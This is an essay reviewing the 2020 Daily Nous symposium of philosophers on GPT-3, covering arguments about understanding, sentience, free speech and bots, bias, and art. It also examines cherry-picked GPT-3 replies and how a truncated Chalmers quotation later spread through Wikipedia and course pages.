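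Askell invented a language called Roish and gave GPT-3 a task in it, and GPT-3's first output followed the rule. Its training data almost certainly contained no Roish, though it contained many similar patterns. Askell asked whether GPT-3 was generalising to a new task or combining things it had already seen, and said she had begun to doubt that the two were easy to separate. The same doubt applies to GPT-3's arithmetic, which *Imitating Imitation* uses to show that the model was not copying answers from its training text. Even if a particular sum was not in that text, the model may have assembled the answer from pieces of other sums.

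The rest of Askell's evidence is mixed. Given a single example, GPT-3 matched the best results at the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. It did poorly on natural language inference, which involves judging whether a text implies or contradicts a statement. She suggested that some failures might come from the prompt, because a few lines may not be enough to show a model which task to perform, even if it could perform it. If so, a low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability than it seems. Askell asked philosophers to predict which tasks that are easy for humans the models would fail.

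Askell also asked what would count as a sign of sentience in such a system. People judge sentience in animals by their behaviour and by the structure and evolution of their nervous systems. Behaviour is a weak guide to sentience in a model with no stable identity. The model has learned from people how they describe their feelings, so it would be likely to describe pain whether or not it feels any. Askell thought raising the question too early would do little harm, but raising it too late could do a lot.

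Researchers have since begun to look for signs inside the models. Ford (2026), in *What should AI be to us?*, describes studies by academics and by Anthropic suggesting that some of a model's internal states are available for it to use and report, while others are not. Philosophers call this kind of availability "access consciousness", and a system could have it without feeling anything. Other researchers found that models behave differently while representing the concept of pain. This falls well short of showing that they are in pain, and Askell's question remains open.

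### Bots and free speech

Justin Khoo's essay defends regulating bots, or even banning some uses of them, to protect free speech, because they could flood online discussion with invented news and bad-faith arguments. His argument relies on a view about what bots understand.

He begins by arguing that free speech protects the communication of thoughts and ideas to others, not merely the making of speech-like sounds. Bots have no communicative intentions and do not know what their words express, so their output has no claim to protection. But a person sets the bot to work, and one might see the bot as that person's megaphone. Limiting bots would then limit the means by which people speak. The US Supreme Court objected to such a limit in *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision that freed corporations to spend money on political advocacy.

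Khoo accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion from it. The usual liberal defence of free speech, which he traces to John Stuart Mill, is that truth emerges from a marketplace of ideas in which people can voice and discuss unpopular opinions. That marketplace works only if people can make sincere assertions and have others take them seriously. Mobs of bots that spread falsehoods and disrupt every discussion prevent this, so the defence of free speech also supports restraining the people who deploy them. Heavy spending on misleading political advertisements does the same damage, and Khoo concludes that the government may limit it too, contrary to *Citizens United*.

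Khoo supported the claim that bots do not know what they are saying by linking to the Chinese Room, John Searle's 1980 thought experiment. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering Chinese messages with Chinese symbols. The answers convince people outside the room, but the person understands none of them. Searle concluded that a computer does not understand language merely by manipulating symbols according to a program. A commenter named Robert pointed out that this argument was much stronger than Khoo needed, since it would apply to any program, however advanced. Most people trying to build AGI presumably reject it, but they might agree that the bots of 2020 had no thoughts, for instance because the bots had no bodies or failed the Turing test. Khoo replied that he accepted some version of Searle's argument for systems like GPT-3, but had not meant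 to suggest that it was the only argument or the best one.

People still use the Chinese Room argument. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, associates it with those who think that language models have passed the test but are not intelligent. Khoo could reach his conclusion without it, because his case for restraining users rests on the damage to discussion, which would be the same even if the bots understood everything they said.

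The comparison with political spending is a greater risk to his argument. Khoo concedes that either both freedoms deserve protection or neither does, so a reader who thinks *Citizens United* was rightly decided can conclude that the use of bots deserves protection. He also does not say who would decide which assertions are sincere, a power that a government could abuse.

Bots could disrupt discussions and keep sincere people from being heard without changing anyone's mind, so Khoo's case does not depend on how persuasive the bots are.

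### Bias, imitation, taste and attachment

Annette Zimmermann writes about the harm a language model can do by reproducing its sources faithfully. Her example comes from OpenAI's own paper, which lists the descriptive words GPT-3 favoured for each sex, including "lazy", "large" and "fantastic" for men and "bubbly", "naughty" and "petite" for women. She argues that better engineering alone would not fix this, because designers have to make contested choices. Someone who builds a tool to predict reoffending must decide what "high risk" means, and that decision affects which groups the tool will treat unjustly. In her view, even a technically perfect model would produce unjust results in an unjust society. She accepts human performance as a standard for something like the Turing test, but considers it a bad one for justice, where the human record is poor. She advises asking what a tool is for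 and how it shifts power, and debating social practices before automating them. As she acknowledges, the argument applies to any system that learns from human records, though a model used on GPT-3's scale could spread the damage further.

Regina Rini argues that GPT-3 is neither a mind nor entirely a machine, but a statistical abstraction of millions of minds, drawn from what they have written. She says that sending it a question is therefore the closest anyone has come to talking to the zeitgeist. She expected its commercial descendants to blend in online whether or not they could pass a strict Turing test, because most exchanges between strangers there are brief and practical, and someone who wants directions has no reason to check who is giving them. She asks whether it will feel alienating or liberating when readers can't distinguish your words from a bot's and don't care whether there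 is any "you" behind them. She also foresaw a loop in which bots repeat human opinions, people take the result for public opinion, and the next model learns from all of it. She offers no remedy and says she has "no idea" whether expressing a view in public will still seem worthwhile.

C. Thi Nguyen doesn't object in principle to art made by AI, but he distrusts the institutions that will train it. Netflix, his example, can measure how many hours people watch and how fast they finish a series, but it can't easily measure whether a drama has refined anyone's moral sensitivity, so it optimizes for the hours. To make *good* art, an AI needs an enormous collection of examples sorted into better and worse. Nobody can sort that many by hand with any subtlety, so developers will fall back on likes, clicks or view counts. Games worry him most, because much of the industry already treats addictiveness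 as quality. His argument is weakest in assuming that a developer must choose between careful judgement and scale, since a model might learn a good deal about taste from criticism in its training text. But his complaint is mainly about the model's owner, and it would still apply, because a model that had learned what critics value would still produce addictive games if its owner rewarded it for them.

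Henry Shevlin's essay describes a mock interview in which GPT-3 simulated the novelist Terry Pratchett, who had died in 2015. The simulated Pratchett said it was scared and asked for help, and within minutes of starting GPT-3, Shevlin was comforting it. He felt obliged to do so even though he was sure that he was not dealing with a mind in any meaningful sense. He predicted that people would form lasting attachments to such systems, pursue friendships and love affairs with them, and perhaps demand rights for them. He considered these feelings misplaced and wanted philosophers to help society prepare for them. Ford reports that in 2026 the Associated Press told journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand" and advised them to avoid language that gives these systems human characteristics. The rule doesn't show how many people have become attached to chatbots, and Shevlin's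 experience suggests that it will not prevent such attachments, because he felt obliged to console GPT-3 despite knowing how it worked.

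## Reactions in 2020 and later use of the quotation

Shevlin's conversation with the imitation Pratchett was private, but other people soon used GPT-3 to write replies to the nine essays and posted the results on Twitter and on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. The comments on Daily Nous include a link to one of these replies, described there as "the only appropriate and civilized response to this roundtable". Daily Nous then added extracts from four such replies to the end of the post and mentioned them in its title.

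### GPT-3 answers the philosophers

According to a note above the extracts by Zimmermann and colleagues, someone gave GPT-3 a prompt, usually a few times, and posted the best reply. Readers knew about the selection but could not tell how much the rejected replies differed from the chosen one.

GPT-3's responses to the same prompt could differ completely. The Hacker News user minimaxir posted a reply in which GPT-3 denies that it is conscious or can feel pain, and adds that it is responding only "to defend my honor". The denial came from the prompt, which introduced the text as GPT-3's rebuttal of people who thought it was conscious. But in another response to that prompt, GPT-3 congratulated its readers on correctly guessing that it was sentient, then named Facebook as its maker. A third kept repeating that it was a neural network and not self-aware. In a fourth, the speaker was a crime-predicting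 system living in China that felt sad for victims and jealous of better AIs. Someone choosing among these responses could have published either a denial of consciousness or a claim to it, so the published reply is no evidence about whether GPT-3 was conscious.

The extract credited to another Hacker News user, dougmwne, is more appealing. The narrator reads a paper, recognises its own thought process in it, remembers that it is a computer and drops the subject. On its own, the extract reads like a wry comment on the symposium. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, quoted it and called GPT-3's replies the highlights of the article.

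The GitHub user sidedwards preserved the whole text, a rambling science-fiction story, in *GPT-3 on philosophers*. In the story, Google DeepMind rather than OpenAI builds GPT-1 and spends five years training it on philosophy. GPT-2 can hold a conversation on many subjects, but soon afterwards the researchers cannot get the computer to converse at all. Right after the last line of the extract, the narrator declares that it has solved the problem of free will by proving that humans have none. The narrator later stops eating and sleeping, and at first blames hunger for its sluggish thoughts. Vallor had complained that GPT-3 could not hold a position for the length of an essay, and the full story supports her complaint much better than the extract does.

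Raphaël Millière, a philosopher then at Columbia University, posted his version on Twitter. In the extract on Daily Nous, GPT-3 writes to human philosophers that they often mistake all intelligent behaviour for a form of reasoning. The objection sounds sensible, but it is hard to show that any of the nine essayists made this mistake.

In September 2020 Millière described what was probably the same text in *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit*, published in Nautilus. He had used an online service based on GPT-3 to produce a philosophical essay about GPT-3, which took little effort but involved "some cherry-picking over several trials". Several colleagues told him that it could pass for the work of a first-year undergraduate and get a decent grade. That is impressive for a program that nobody had trained to write philosophy essays, but his colleagues were judging the best of several attempts,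 so their opinion is weak evidence of what GPT-3 would usually have written.

The Guardian edited GPT-3's work more heavily, publishing an opinion piece under GPT-3's name that its editors had assembled from eight outputs. They remarked that this "was no different to editing a human op-ed", although human columnists rarely submit eight drafts to be combined. Askell was more careful in her symposium essay, where she labelled a comic story about the mathematician Georg Cantor as cherry-picked and said whether her other examples were GPT-3's first or second attempt. Its first attempt at explaining the hard problem of consciousness contained an invented quotation from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. Another GPT-3 text, an imaginary interview with Chalmers, credited him with Nagel's paper "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?"

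Millière explained such errors using Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, in which a liar cares about the truth enough to hide it, while a bullshitter wants to persuade and does not care whether the words are true. Millière acknowledged that GPT-3 has no wish to persuade anyone, but he called it "an artificial bullshit engine" because it has no concern for truth either. Vallor had also used the word "bullshit" for its output. Millière expected that, as a side effect, people might dismiss an opponent's argument by accusing the opponent of being a computer. He had reason to worry because a self-help article written by GPT-3 had just reached the top of Hacker News, and hardly anyone there had suspected that a computer wrote it.

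One commenter on Daily Nous predicted that software would soon write essays "good-enough for a B" at a price almost any student could afford, and advised teachers to consider giving up the take-home essay. Another had already sent the post to worried friends in an English department. A third, who had worked in language-technology start-ups in the 1980s and had come to think that AI might arrive by 2045, now thought, "with more than a little terror", that it was here. Chalmers was among the calmer writers on the page and still expected human-level AGI to be decades away.

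### The worm and the structure of GPT-3

Chalmers used GPT-3 to answer a question about consciousness in the comments. In his essay he had written that he was open to the idea that a worm with 302 neurons is conscious, so he was also open to the idea that GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, is conscious. He expected any consciousness in GPT-3 to be far simpler than a human's, and added that much depended on what kind of processing was going on among the parameters.

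Chalmers compares the worm's neurons with GPT-3's parameters, but a parameter is roughly the strength of a connection between two units in the network, so its counterpart in the worm is a connection between neurons. The correction hardly matters, because the worm has only a few thousand connections, still far fewer than GPT-3 has parameters. His inference from the worm to GPT-3 is more open to dispute. Someone might take the worm seriously because it is alive and has a body that it must keep alive, and GPT-3 has neither feature. Chalmers has long argued that consciousness depends on a system's organisation rather than its material, and the inference is natural on that view. But a reader who thinks that consciousness needs a living body has no reason to accept it.

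A commenter named Hasen objected on different grounds, with an argument of Chalmers's own against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. In outline:

1. Physical descriptions of the world describe only its structure and dynamics, or how things are arranged and how they change.
2. From truths about structure and dynamics, one can deduce only more truths of that kind.
3. Truths about consciousness are not truths of that kind.
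4. So nobody can deduce the truths about consciousness from a physical description.

GPT-3's parameter count and the processing among its parameters are facts about structure and dynamics. Hasen asked whether Chalmers could argue from these facts to consciousness without contradicting himself, and whether he had any reason besides the parameter count.

Chalmers entered both questions into GPT-3 repeatedly until it produced answers he could endorse, and posted those answers with his own notes in brackets. GPT-3's answer to the first question was that the argument was sound but left open whether GPT-3 was conscious. In its example, an observer who knows that a man named Bob has a house and two cars can infer little about his state of mind, but if someone has broken into the house, the observer can safely conclude that Bob has fears and concerns. Chalmers called this "the key point", and wrote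 that structure can be evidence for consciousness "even if it does not constitute consciousness".

His distinction answers the objection. The argument against physicalism rules out *deducing* consciousness from structure, but evidence can be good without being deductive proof. A wet street is evidence of rain, even though a burst pipe could also have wetted it. Chalmers saw that GPT-3's story about Bob could be used to make this point, but his own note makes it more clearly. In the story, the observer can conclude that Bob is worried about the break-in only by assuming that Bob has a mind, and whether GPT-3 has a mind is the point in dispute.

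Chalmers agreed with GPT-3's answer to the second question, that the number of parameters is no good reason to believe that a system is conscious. The reason given was that information can be encoded in numbers in many ways, which are unlikely all to have the same result. Chalmers added that the number is still part of a good reason not to *disbelieve* that a system is conscious, although GPT-3's rich information-processing structure mattered more. His point removes only one ground for dismissing the possibility, namely that GPT-3 is too simple.

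Hasen then asked what kind of structure counts as evidence, and cited a dilemma from the philosopher Ned Block. A test that requires human-like physiology would exclude conscious Martians whose bodies work differently, but one based only on abstract functional organisation might count far too many systems as conscious. Chalmers did not reply in the thread.

Chalmers came closer to an answer in a talk of November 2022, published the next year. Many people who study consciousness regard the ability to use information across many domains as one of its central signs, and Chalmers pointed out that even GPT-3 had shown significant generality. In 2020 he had treated GPT-3's range as a sign of intelligence and based his openness to its being conscious on a comparison with a worm, but he now took the range itself as some evidence of consciousness. Hasen could therefore look for generality, although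 the argument does not settle whether a system could have it and feel nothing.

Chalmers added that people who saw such behaviour without knowing how it worked would once have taken it as fairly strong evidence of consciousness, but that learning about a model's architecture or training might undercut that evidence. He concluded that there was no strong evidence that current language models were conscious, but "at least some limited reason to take the hypothesis seriously". He was referring to the models of 2022, so his conclusion does not cover the agents of late 2026, which differ from GPT-3 in memory and capabilities.

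### The quotation without its first word

Chalmers's remarks on consciousness have reached fewer people than his praise. In November 2026, Wikipedia's article on GPT-3 still quoted his description of the model as "one of the most interesting and important AI systems ever produced". The quotation is accurate, but Wikipedia's editors left out "Nevertheless" and "instantly", as well as the preceding admission that GPT-3 contained no major new technology. Without "instantly", a reader cannot tell that Chalmers was giving a first impression of a model that few people had used.

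The quotation appears in a list of reviews, after a New York Times columnist's "more than a little terrifying" and before Wired's report of chills across Silicon Valley. The article mentions that nine philosophers wrote for Daily Nous but quotes only Chalmers. Its criticism of GPT-3 comes from others, including Marcus and the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, who called GPT-3 unsafe. In the symposium, Vallor denied that GPT-3 understood anything, and Montemayor judged it still far from the kind of attention that genuine communication needs, but someone who knew the symposium only from this list could easily assume that the philosophers were enthusiastic.

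Saylor Academy, which offers free online courses, includes the quotation twice on a course page that it last changed in March 2023. The page is almost certainly a copy of an older version of the Wikipedia article, since most of its sentences match Wikipedia's nearly word for word and it carries the same type of licence. The quotation appears among the reviews, as on Wikipedia, and also near the top of the page. If Saylor copied the text unchanged, the Wikipedia article's introduction once included the quotation, and editors later removed it from there.

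The copy also helps to date the quotation's addition to Wikipedia. The latest dated event in it is Microsoft's exclusive licence for GPT-3, of September 22, 2020, and it does not mention that OpenAI opened access to everyone in November 2021. An article on GPT-3 would probably have included that news, so the copied version probably predates it. If so, the quotation was added within about sixteen months of the symposium. It was on Wikipedia by March 2023 in any case.

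The quotation's position near the top of the course page is more misleading than the missing words. The paragraph opens with the claim that people can hardly distinguish GPT-3's text from human writing, mentions OpenAI's warnings about the dangers, and then quotes Chalmers. A student would naturally conclude that the quality of the writing had impressed him. But in the next sentence of his essay, Chalmers says GPT-3 is important "not just because of" its conversation and writing. In the introduction to the page, Saylor asks students whether GPT-3 makes them think of a "brave new world", and the shortened quotation suits that question better than the essay would.

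Other writers quoted different sentences from Chalmers. Rapaport, in his paper on language models and the Turing test, quoted the remark that GPT-3 seemed closer than any other system to passing the test, including the warning that "closer" does not mean "close". Downes quoted only the sentence about "principled limitations" involving perception and action, which he counted among the philosophers' good points. He left out the next sentence, in which Chalmers suggests a way around them. Chalmers therefore appears as an admirer of GPT-3 in Wikipedia and as a sceptic in Downes, although both quote him accurately.

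Other contributors' arguments were also shortened. When Zimmermann summarised the symposium for CITP, Princeton's technology-policy centre, she kept Vallor's claim that understanding is a lifelong social labour and her prediction that the next version of GPT-3 would not be intelligent either. She cut the lines between them about a model with no history, so the summary gives Vallor's conclusion without the part of her argument that readers can now test.

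In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, the psychologists Binz and Schulz (2022) start from a disagreement between people who see "some form of general intelligence" in large models and people who think the models are far from a human understanding of language. "Some form" is a little stronger than Chalmers's "hints". Binz and Schulz also describe GPT-3 much as Askell does, calling it an experiment in scaling up known algorithms and explaining in-context learning in nearly her words.

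Unlike the people posting replies, Binz and Schulz set GPT-3 to give the same answer every time, so they could not pick the best of several attempts. They gave it 12 classic puzzles from psychology. It got six right, and its six mistakes were ones that people commonly make. However, these famous puzzles may have been in its training text, and small changes led it to wrong answers. In one puzzle, the solver must choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. GPT-3 chose correctly, which most people do not, but it chose wrongly when Binz and Schulz listed the same cards in a different order. They then gave it more than 13,000 choices between gambles, generated by a program so that it could not simply repeat a well-known answer. The full-sized GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people, while three smaller versions did no better than chance. These results give a fair picture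 of what "hints" could mean in practice.

In 2023 Daily Nous held a second symposium, on the language models that followed GPT-3. If the Daily Nous editor was right about how few readers knew of GPT-3 in July 2020, Chalmers was introducing the model to most of his audience and had to explain in a sentence why it mattered. People writing an encyclopedia article have to do the same, which may be why Wikipedia's editors chose his sentence.
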